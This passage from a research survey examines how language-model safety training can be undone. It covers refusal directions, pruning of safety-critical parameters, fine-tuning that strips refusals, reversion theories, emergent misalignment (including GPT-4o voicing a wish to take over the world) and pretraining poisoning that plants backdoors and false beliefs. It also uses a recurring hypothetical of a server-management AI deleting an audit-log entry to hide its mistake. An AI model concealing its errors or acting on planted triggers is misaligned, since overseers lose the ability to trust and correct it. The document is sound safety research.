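Later work suggests that refusal is probably better described as controlled by a few directions than by one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks the ability to help. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, apparently because the different kinds share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

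*Minionese* also reports a finding by Zhao and colleagues that is more relevant to suppression. They separated the direction that represents whether a request is harmful from the one that triggers refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the second while the first stays active. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar within a single reply. When researchers insert the kind of marker that opens an assistant's turn and read the model's activations there, the activations distinguish harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the model has written into a harmful answer. A model that complies with a dangerous request may therefore still be able to recognise danger, although it could use that knowledge for good or ill.

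Refusal also depends on a small share of a model's parameters. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the parameters of two Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for ordinary tasks. About 3 per cent of the parameters mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent originally.

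When the team removed the parameters most important for refusal without first subtracting those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. A model therefore uses many of the same parameters for refusal and for ordinary tasks. This makes sense, because a model must understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

If fine-tuning worked by damaging this small set of parameters, freezing them should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues tried this while training on harmless instructions:

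| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen, starting with those most important for safety. Fine-tuning seems able to make the model comply by changing whichever weights are not frozen. The weights that refusal depends on in the released model are therefore a poor guide to which weights an attacker needs to change.

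### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies a subspace, a limited set of directions in which the parameters can move, and that fine-tuning can avoid it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version,

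Δ = W_aligned − W_base

and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and measured how much of each new change lay in those directions.

About the same share of the change to the model lay in the main alignment directions for mathematics training as for harmful training. In both cases, keeping only that part of the change made training more effective than keeping an equally large part chosen at random. When the training data mixed the two, removing that part reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Any change in these directions appears to have a large effect, whatever the training data.

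The researchers also compared the changes with each other. In the main comparison, the change from training on harmful answers had more in common with the change from mathematics training than with the change from reversing alignment, although reversing alignment and harmful training both make a model less safe. Activations gave no clearer separation, since two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with harmless ones.

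*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) concludes that methods for locating safety parameters don't consistently pick out the same region when researchers use different datasets. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, found that safety training with LoRA produces changes almost at right angles to the model's main directions. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. How separate safety is from the rest of the model may depend partly on how the developer added it.

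These results conflict less than they seem to. Arditi's team showed that interfering with one direction is enough to stop refusals, which can be true even if much of what matters for safety lies outside that direction. The comparisons by Ponkshe and colleagues concentrate on the directions that account for most of the variation, so they could miss one that controls refusal but accounts for very little. Their comparisons do undermine the hope of protecting safety by preventing changes to one region of the weights.

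### How harmless training can reach sensitive parameters

If refusal is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, it is puzzling that training on mathematics affects it, because that training should miss those directions. A random step in a space of n dimensions has on average only d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. For a hundred sensitive directions among a billion parameters, that fraction is one ten-millionth.

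Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can begin by missing the sensitive directions and then curve towards them. They measure safety as the average log-probability that a model gives to safe answers. If θ* stands for the released model's parameters, a small change Δθ reduces this measure by approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in each direction. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … give the sensitivity of successive directions, from the highest down. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the d most sensitive directions, and let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, so that training moves the parameters along −g. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, in which ε is small and λ and γ are positive:

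1. Σ_{j>d} λⱼ ≤ ε and λ_d ≥ λ. The model's safety is highly sensitive in d directions and hardly sensitive in the rest.
2. ‖P g(θ*)‖ ≤ ε. Fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
3. ‖F^{1/2} P ∇g(θ*) g(θ*)‖ ≥ γ. The path of training bends towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by

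θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g(θ*) + (t²/2) ∇g(θ*) g(θ*)

The second part of the condition makes the first term nearly harmless. The third part ensures that the second term moves the model in the sensitive directions, by a distance that grows with t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the amount of training makes the loss sixteen times as large. A model could therefore seem safe early in fine-tuning and then deteriorate abruptly, and a defence that checks only the initial direction of training would miss this.

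Springer and colleagues' claim that the deterioration is structurally inevitable applies only when the condition holds. They measured the condition's first part on two small models and found that sensitivity was concentrated. They didn't measure γ because it would take too much computation, so nobody knows how often ordinary training data satisfies the third part. The two main theorems also don't guarantee the fourth-power law without a further argument about an error term. This term appears in the theorem that converts distance into lost safety, and it can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

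The experiments partly support the theory. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The models initially scored 1.24 and 1.11. Full fine-tuning raised scores to between 1.38 and 3.42 on ordinary harmless data, and to around 3.7 on bad medical or risky financial advice. A measure of how far the weights had moved in sensitive directions generally separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed for one set of general instructions chosen for its risk and for models trained with LoRA. Two of the six LoRA runs on harmless data left the model no more harmful than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning inevitably weakens safety.

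This measure also compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether training moved in the sensitive directions from the first step or turned toward them later.

Wang and colleagues, whose model's safety collapsed late in training, tracked the model's movement along the way. They defined a "danger" direction by training a copy of the model on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction by giving another copy safety training. As the model learned from harmless instructions, it moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety one. The late collapse fits the geometric account, but the fast early movement doesn't obviously fit, because under that account movement into sensitive directions starts slowly and accelerates. This casts doubt on the account but doesn't refute it, since the danger direction isn't the same as the theory's sensitive directions.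 A simpler explanation may be that a model's safety survives a certain amount of movement and fails beyond it.

### A disrupted route from recognition to refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of fine-tuning on harmless data, combines several of these ideas. It proposes that safety training connects refusal to the model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests, and that this fine-tuning disrupts the connection near the output but leaves the ability intact.

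One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 general instructions. The Llama model's attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. Extra safety training beforehand, with 256 or about 10,000 examples, lowered the initial rate to zero, but the same 100 instructions then raised it to 85.7 and 59.6 per cent respectively.

An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning damages safety because the gradients of particular examples conflict with it. To test this, the team trained on the 100 least conflicting examples, as selected by each of two published methods. The attack success rate for the Llama model was 52.7 per cent with the first method and 66.7 per cent with the second, compared with 76.2 per cent for a random selection. Conflicting examples make the damage worse, but harmless data can cause it without them.

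The researchers then measured how sensitive each layer's parameters were, using the same kind of matrix as Springer's team. After fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the final layer had increased 11.2 times, compared with only 1.2 times for a science quiz. They also converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. The signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended up stronger.

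In a further experiment, copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal words. This is weak evidence that the change is in the final layer. Those activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would have this effect wherever in the network the change began. The layer-by-layer measurements are better evidence of its location.

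Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology, without any retraining, cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one version of the Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. We would expect the apology to have this effect if alignment is shallow, but a base model also responds to such an opening, so this test alone can't show that anything from safety training survived. The recovery with ten examples is stronger evidence, but the researchers checked for side effects mainly with knowledge tests, which wouldn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

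The training also damaged more than refusals. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively limited, but the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent, close to guessing, after 5,000. LoRA did much less damage. With the same 100 examples, the attack success rate was 2.4 per cent and the MMLU score hardly changed, although the attack success rate reached 44.8 per cent after 5,000 examples. The largest losses of safety from harmless data therefore come from a form of training that also damages the model in other ways. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in much larger models, or in those whose safety training relied on reinforcement learning.

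### What may lie beneath a refusal

If this account is right, safety training suppresses what pretraining taught but leaves much of it in place, and later fine-tuning does the same to what safety training taught. A stripped model would then still contain most of the mechanisms behind its refusals, which is another reason not to treat it as a base model.

The evidence for suppression is strongest for knowledge, such as how to recognise or answer a dangerous request. There is much less evidence for dispositions. An AI system that could delete the log entry recording its own mistake has no request to refuse, and its decision doesn't begin with an apology, so measuring the first few words of a reply, or the direction that triggers refusal, is little help in predicting what it will do.

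Safety training changes a model's parameters only slightly, but that doesn't show that the base model's inclinations are still there. In GPT-2 Medium, equally small changes cut toxic output by more than half. If small changes can affect behaviour that much, they could also change the model's inclinations.

In a convincing test, modelled on the toxicity experiment, researchers would identify what produces a disposition in a base model, check that it is still present after post-training, and reactivate it without training on examples of the behaviour. This is difficult even for toxic language, where the known vectors account for less than a quarter of the effect. None of these studies attempted it for a tendency such as concealing mistakes. The speed with which a model's refusals can be removed does not indicate whether it has a harmful disposition, a benign one or no settled disposition.

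## Whether a fine-tuned model returns to its pretrained behaviour

A model whose refusals have been removed by fine-tuning may revert to its base model's behaviour or imitate the new training data. It may also switch to another character it had already learned, such as a villain from fiction, because the new data resembles what that character would write. The same model can show a mixture of these behaviours.

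An earlier example described an AI system that looks after a company's servers and has made a mistake that the audit log records. Suppose someone removes its safety training by training it on a hundred answers to dangerous requests. If it reverts to its pretrained behaviour, it will treat the log entry as the base model would when playing an AI system, so web text about AI could affect the outcome. If it only imitates its new data, it will answer dangerous requests but have no particular reason to alter the log. If it takes on a different character, it may delete the entry even though no example involved anything similar. Web text would be responsible for that only if the character came from there.

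| Outcome | Source of the behaviour | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | pretraining | The model resembles its base model, whatever the new data contained |
| Imitation | the new examples | The behaviour follows the examples and weakens on tasks unlike them |
| Change of character | a character the model learned earlier | The model behaves badly in ways that the examples didn't contain and the base model seldom shows |

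A rise in harmful answers fits all three rows. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the model stripped of its safety training with its base model and with copies trained on different data.

### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues make the best-known case that fine-tuned models revert to their pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to a spring, with alignment stretching the model away from its pretrained state and further fine-tuning letting it return.

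Their theorem treats a language model as a text compressor. A model can encode a passage in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigns to the passage, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and training it on new data changes how well it fits the old data.

Suppose a model learns from pretraining data D₁, alignment data D₂ and a small amount of new data D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem is

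dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "of the same order as, apart from a constant factor". Ji and colleagues take this to mean that a little new data degrades the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of alignment data,

k = 10,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 1,000.

Suppose the new data changes the average loss (the negative log-probability per token) on pretraining text by 0.0001. Ignoring the constant, the loss on alignment data then changes by about 0.1. If both losses rise, the typical probability of a token falls by 0.01% in the pretraining text and by almost 10% in the alignment data.

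There is a shorter way to see where the factor k comes from. A model trained on both datasets together settles where the total loss, kL₁ + L₂, is lowest. Here L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two datasets, and L₁ counts k times because there is k times as much pretraining data. At the bottom of a valley the ground is flat, so a small step in any direction leaves the total almost unchanged:

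kΔL₁ + ΔL₂ ≈ 0, and therefore ΔL₂ ≈ −kΔL₁.

As in the theorem, the loss on alignment data changes k times as much as the loss on pretraining data, but the two move in opposite directions. Ji and colleagues conclude that both fits get worse because their proof drops a term as large as the result it keeps. Restoring that term reverses the sign for the pretraining data. When the fit to the alignment data worsens, the fit to the pretraining data should therefore improve very slightly, which is consistent with reversion. But the alignment fit can also improve, and it does in the theorem's own setting, where the new data is unrelated to the rest, because the extra data makes the model's predictions less sharp. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that alignment is more sensitive to further training than pretraining is, but not the claim that further training generally harms alignment.

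The theorem also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets at once. Developers train in sequence, and someone who fine-tunes a released model rarely mixes in the earlier data. In the example, ten million new tokens would be a millionth of the combined data, too little to change a jointly trained model noticeably. In sequential training, however, those tokens determine every update during fine-tuning, which is how a hundred examples can remove a model's refusals. A model trained in sequence also isn't at the lowest point of the total loss, so the argument about the valley doesn't apply to it.

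Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and many others are rare. They name this as the main limitation of their theory, but it is probably less serious than the assumption of joint training, since the argument from the lowest point gives the factor k without assuming a Pareto distribution. They also treat the datasets as independent, although developers now put a lot of assistant-like text into midtraining.

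### What the elasticity experiments measured

In one of two tests of their idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved copies at three points along the way. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. If models resist leaving their pretrained state, moving a later copy back toward an earlier one should be easier than the reverse.

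Going back was easier than going forward in all 27 comparisons, judged by the training loss, though the margin varied widely. With the general instructions in Alpaca, one pair of copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a loss of 0.227 going back and 0.323 going forward. With TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the closest pair of copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a loss of 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

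This is indirect evidence, because the two directions use different text. An earlier copy may write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss of any model trained on them. All the copies also come from a single round of fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons measures a return to the pretrained model.

The other experiment comes closer to removing safety training. The team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had seen more of the positive or safe data scored better at first, but their scores fell faster under the opposite training before the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as a rebound towards the pretrained state and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it.

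Imitation of the new training data could produce much the same curve. The second round of training used examples of exactly the behaviour the test measured, so scores would fall in any model that learned from them, and the fall would slow once the model had learned most of what it could from the data. Models that started with higher scores also had further to fall.

The results on scale are harder to explain in other ways. Rebound was stronger in Qwen models with 7 billion parameters than in those with half a billion, and it grew with the amount of pretraining in successive versions of a small model called TinyLlama. The theorem predicts the second result, since more pretraining data means a larger k. But larger models, and those with more pretraining, may also learn new tasks faster, whether or not the tasks return them to their pretrained behaviour.

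The team then reversed the order, training models on negative reviews before positive ones, and found the same pattern. The elasticity they measured is therefore not specific to bad behaviour. If a base model tends to play a well-behaved AI assistant, a model that reverts to the base model's behaviour should be well behaved too.

### Rebound and the trace of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, dropped the assumption of joint training and worked out how a model's safety changes from one update to the next. In the simplest version of their theory, an answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect the scores of similar ones. Let S be the probability of a safe answer, a the distribution of the model's answers when they are safe, b the distribution when they are unsafe, and p the distribution of answers in the new training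 data. One update with learning rate η changes S by approximately

ΔS = η S(1 − S) [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive when the training data looks more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the model's range of safe answers is. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same safe answer, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

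To take an invented example, suppose a model answers safely 90 per cent of the time. It uses one refusal for 80 per cent of its safe answers and another for the rest, so Σaᵢ² = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Its unsafe answers spread evenly over ten possibilities, so Σbᵢ² = 0.1. The rebound force is then

−0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ −0.60.

| New training data | Driving force | Rebound force | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
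| resembles safe and unsafe answers equally | 0 | −0.60 | −0.054η |
| matches the model's unsafe answers | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.063η |
| matches the model's safe answers | +0.68 | −0.60 | +0.007η |

In this example, neutral data reduces safety almost as fast as unsafe data does. If the model had instead chosen evenly among ten refusals, the rebound force would have been only −0.08, so repetitive refusals are easier to remove.

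The rebound force depends only on what the model currently outputs, not on the pretrained model. With neutral data and constant narrowness, S would settle where the two rebound terms cancel, at 0.1 / (0.68 + 0.1) ≈ 0.13, whether the base model had been safe 5 or 95 per cent of the time. The theory can therefore explain why refusals are unstable without assuming any memory of pretraining. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its main assumption, that training on one text keeps roughly the same relative effect on others, doesn't hold during pretraining.

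They tested the prediction about narrowness by training base models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by another model, or those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, both under harmful fine-tuning and under training on general instructions. They didn't measure the forces directly because that would take too much computation in a model of this size.

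A further experiment tested reversion more directly. The researchers trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones until each model's safety score returned to its starting value. If the models had fully reverted, the length of the first round should no longer have mattered. The researchers then measured the average log-probability each model assigned to the first-round data. The table shows the results for one of three runs with Gemma-2-2B, along with a version in which the first round taught harmful advice and the second corrected it.

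| Updates in the first round | 0 (starting model) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Harmful advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

After the longest safety training, the typical probability of a token in the safe answers was about 0.35, compared with 0.25 in the starting model, although both models gave safe answers at the same rate. Some of the jump from the first column to the second may come from the second round of training, which used the same kind of prompts. The steady rise after that is better evidence of a lasting trace. For harmful advice, the probabilities never returned to their starting level, but they didn't rise steadily with the length of training.

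The trace also affected later learning. When Huang and colleagues retrained the models on the first kind of data, those that had trained on it longer the first time relearned it faster, which they call rehearsal priming. This worked in both directions, so models that had lost their safety training regained it quickly, and models that had recovered from training on harmful advice needed only a few updates to become misaligned again.

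Gulati and Raval (2026) reported a similar result in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained a Gemma model that handles both images and text on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then retrained it on harmless examples. The retraining greatly reduced the model's misaligned behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

A model whose safety score has returned to its starting value still differs from the starting model in ways that depend on how it was modified in between, so pure reversion can't explain these traces.

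### A direction that leads back

A model could move only part of the way back to its earlier state. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the large early phases of training create a dominant pattern of behaviour, that later alignment moves the model only slightly away from it, and that further fine-tuning tends to move the model back.

To test this, the researchers used the model's training history to define a reversion direction in its activations, pointing from the aligned model towards a reference point representing the earlier phase. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and used cosine similarity to compare the direction in which it moved with the reversion direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions nearly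 always have a similarity close to 0.

The similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth. In all 24 measurements across runs, it exceeded the level that random movement would reach only one time in a hundred. Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered the similarity after 100 updates from 0.65 to −0.21 and the rate of harmful answers from 19.0 to 8.5 per cent, and the model still learned its new task almost as well.

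This is some of the best evidence for reversion because the blocking experiment shows that movement in the reversion direction contributes to the harm. The training data was also harmless, so imitation can't easily explain the result. However, the evidence is still about harmful answers. The two reference points differ in alignment, so almost any loss of alignment would involve some movement from one towards the other. The researchers don't claim that theirs is the only direction relevant to safety, or that they observed the dominant pattern. A base model's inclinations as an AI system could lie largely outside the direction they measured.

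Aligned models can also still process their base models' internal activations. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that inserting a base model's activations into its aligned version brought back unwanted base behaviour in most of the models tested. Because the base model supplied those activations, the result is stronger evidence that the two models are compatible than that the aligned model would revert on its own.

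### Recovering a base model from gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 only in their post-trained form. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller one that he described as returned to its base. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports his reasoning that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small change should bring back its old way of producing text. Morris trained a small adapter on ordinary web documents, without selecting any harmful examples.

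The resulting model continues a prompt where the original would answer it. In samples on its Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, it responds to a question about the capital of France with a list of other quiz questions. When asked its name, it writes as a 19-year-old called Tiffani who loves to sing. It also gives instructions that OpenAI's model refuses to give, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried.

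The book passages are good evidence that knowledge survived, because the model could hardly have learned them from brief training on unrelated web pages. The change in style is much weaker evidence that the model returned to its pretrained behaviour. Morris trained it to continue web text, so it may only be imitating that text. To tell which is right, one would have to compare its predictions with those of OpenAI's base model, which OpenAI hasn't released. Morris planned to repeat the work on Qwen models, whose developer publishes the base versions, to make such a comparison possible.

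He claimed less than some of the coverage suggested. He said he had recovered the base model's distribution of outputs "with some error", but not its weights. It's uncertain whether he recovered even the distribution, because ordinary web pages differ from the mixture OpenAI trained the model on, particularly if that mixture included a midtraining stage.

Traces of post-training also remained. When prompted in the format of a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot. In OpenAI's chat format, it could still work through reasoning tasks, though less well. This matters for seeding because most people who remove a model's safety training still want an assistant, so they will run it in a chat format, which can bring back the assistant behaviour. Nobody tested how the recovered model behaves when it plays an AI system with a chance to do harm, so the results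 don't show whether any pretrained disposition returned.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's character. They trained GPT-4o and several open-weight models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Some of the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which Betley's team called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

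It differs from the loss of refusals because it can appear in answers to harmless questions, such as what the model would wish for. An assistant that had only stopped refusing would give a harmless answer.

Simple imitation is a poor explanation, since flawed code contains no opinions about humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) tested the case for reversion by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the released assistant, and the assistant after training on flawed code. In one answer to the question about a wish, the speaker wants to kill dangerous people. Giordani calculated the probability of this answer under each model. It was low for the released assistant and much higher, at similar levels, for the other two. Giordani concludes that training on flawed code eroded the alignment and let the base model's behaviour return.

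The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a base model spreads its predictions over many kinds of text and so will assign a higher probability to most strange sentences than a polite assistant does. Assigning a high probability to a supplied sentence is also different from generating it unprompted. Giordani illustrates the pattern mainly with this one answer, although he reports that it holds across datasets.

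The effect of the training data is harder to reconcile with reversion. Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither produced broad misalignment, although the answers in the teaching version were identical to those in the harmful one. If any fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained behaviour, these two datasets should have had a similar effect to the harmful one. Giordani himself found that the two versions of the flawed code pushed the assistant's weights in different and sometimes opposing directions. The model seems to learn something about the kind of speaker who would answer a given request that way.

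*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the models they came from. On average, the fine-tuned versions were more misaligned in many categories, but the variation between versions was often larger than the average change. This also counts against the idea that fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained behaviour, because versions returning to the same behaviour should have ended up more alike.

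The phenomenon also depends on how far training goes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* evaluated more than a million answers across several model families. In some cases, stopping training once a model had learned 75 to 87 per cent of its new task kept it aligned.

### Whether the character comes from pretraining text

If a model switches to a misaligned character, it must have learned that character somewhere. OpenAI researchers looked for it inside GPT-4o in a 2025 study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", became more active after misaligned training. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

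In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and comparison copies on good advice about the same subjects. On eight open-ended questions, the copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, while the comparison copies did so less than half a per cent of the time.

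Harmful training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules. It weakened features connected with refusal, safety and being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in the largest model, without further training, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. The model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans. Only a fifth of the features the researchers selected had any such effect, but features chosen at random almost never did.

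This is good evidence that the models could already play such a character before the harmful training. But the experiment began with released assistants, so the character could have come from pretraining, post-training or both. The strongest feature responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil, which a model might see in safety training as well as on the web.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features most responsible for misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. But the text that activates a feature may not be the text that created it, and the documents came from an open collection used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data.

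The team therefore fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, but this did not reliably make them misaligned. Training on instructions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did, even in models other than the one that wrote them. The content of a story seems to matter less than whether the model learns it as something an assistant would say, although the phrasing of machine-written text may also contribute. The result for the human-written documents doesn't rule out pretraining as a cause of misalignment, since a model that already has a character may learn little from a few more stories about it.

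These models also may not have acquired a single character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked the resulting models to answer questions and describe themselves. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The latter may have acquired a deceitful character, or they may have learned harmful habits without any change in how they represent themselves.

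Gulati and Raval's results also suggest that the model learned habits tied to its training data. Their model, trained on questions about photographs, scored 71 out of 100 for misalignment on unrelated questions with images but 41 on questions without images. If a misaligned character had taken over completely, the two scores should have been similar.

A model's behaviour after fine-tuning depends partly on what it was like before. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded Qwen models' activations on test questions before training them on harmful data, and used these to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation. The activations came from both the pretrained models and the released assistants, so the result doesn't separate the influence of pretraining from that of post-training.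 The misaligned models' scores also usually differed significantly from those of the pretrained models, which is further evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply return a model to its pretrained behaviour.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version, and varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining. The researchers then trained the model to do the tasks normally and fine-tuned it on the misaligned version of one task. When that task was easy, the share of misaligned pretraining data made little difference to how widely the misalignment spread. When it was hard, a measure of the misalignment's spread to other areas, relative to its strength on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased.

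Pretraining may therefore matter most when the misaligned behaviour is too complex for a model to learn from brief fine-tuning. A lasting tendency to hide mistakes might be such a behaviour, but artificial tasks can't show whether it is, because they contain no AI systems or motives. Tice and colleagues found that improving what pretraining taught about AI didn't protect their language models, which were trained on real text. Every model became misaligned after the same kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

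## What planted web text can teach a model and what survives post-training

Researchers study what planted text teaches a model, and what survives post-training, by pretraining models on ordinary web text mixed with documents they wrote themselves, then turning the models into assistants using clean data. Because they know what they planted, they can look for it at every stage.

Planted text might give a model a backdoor, a belief or a disposition. Suppose the server-management system from the earlier examples has made a mistake that appears in the audit log. If it has a backdoor, it deletes the entry when its instructions contain a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. If it has a false belief, such as that the auditors want such entries cleared away, it may delete the entry while trying to do its job properly. If it has a disposition to conceal its mistakes, it deletes the entry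 without a trigger phrase or a false belief about the auditors. Most experiments have used backdoors because they are the easiest to measure. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without the trigger and compare the answers.

Most of these experiments also put the planted documents straight into the training corpus, bypassing the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that public discussion pages are a feasible way to get planted text into pretraining data, but stressed the need to estimate how much of it survives crawling and filtering.

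### Four planted behaviours

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in pretraining data and follow its effects through post-training. They built models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent (100 million) were planted, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with clean data on helpfulness and safety. They trained separate models for four attack goals, and counted a behaviour as persistent if the finished assistant still differed measurably from one trained without planted text.

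| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating confidential text from the prompt | yes | models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | no | a consistent bias towards the planted answer |

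The beliefs came from 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The planted text consisted of conversations in which an assistant always gave the chosen answer. To test the finished models, the researchers asked new questions about the same pairs and compared two prepared answers. The attack succeeded if

p(planted answer | question) > p(alternative answer | question).

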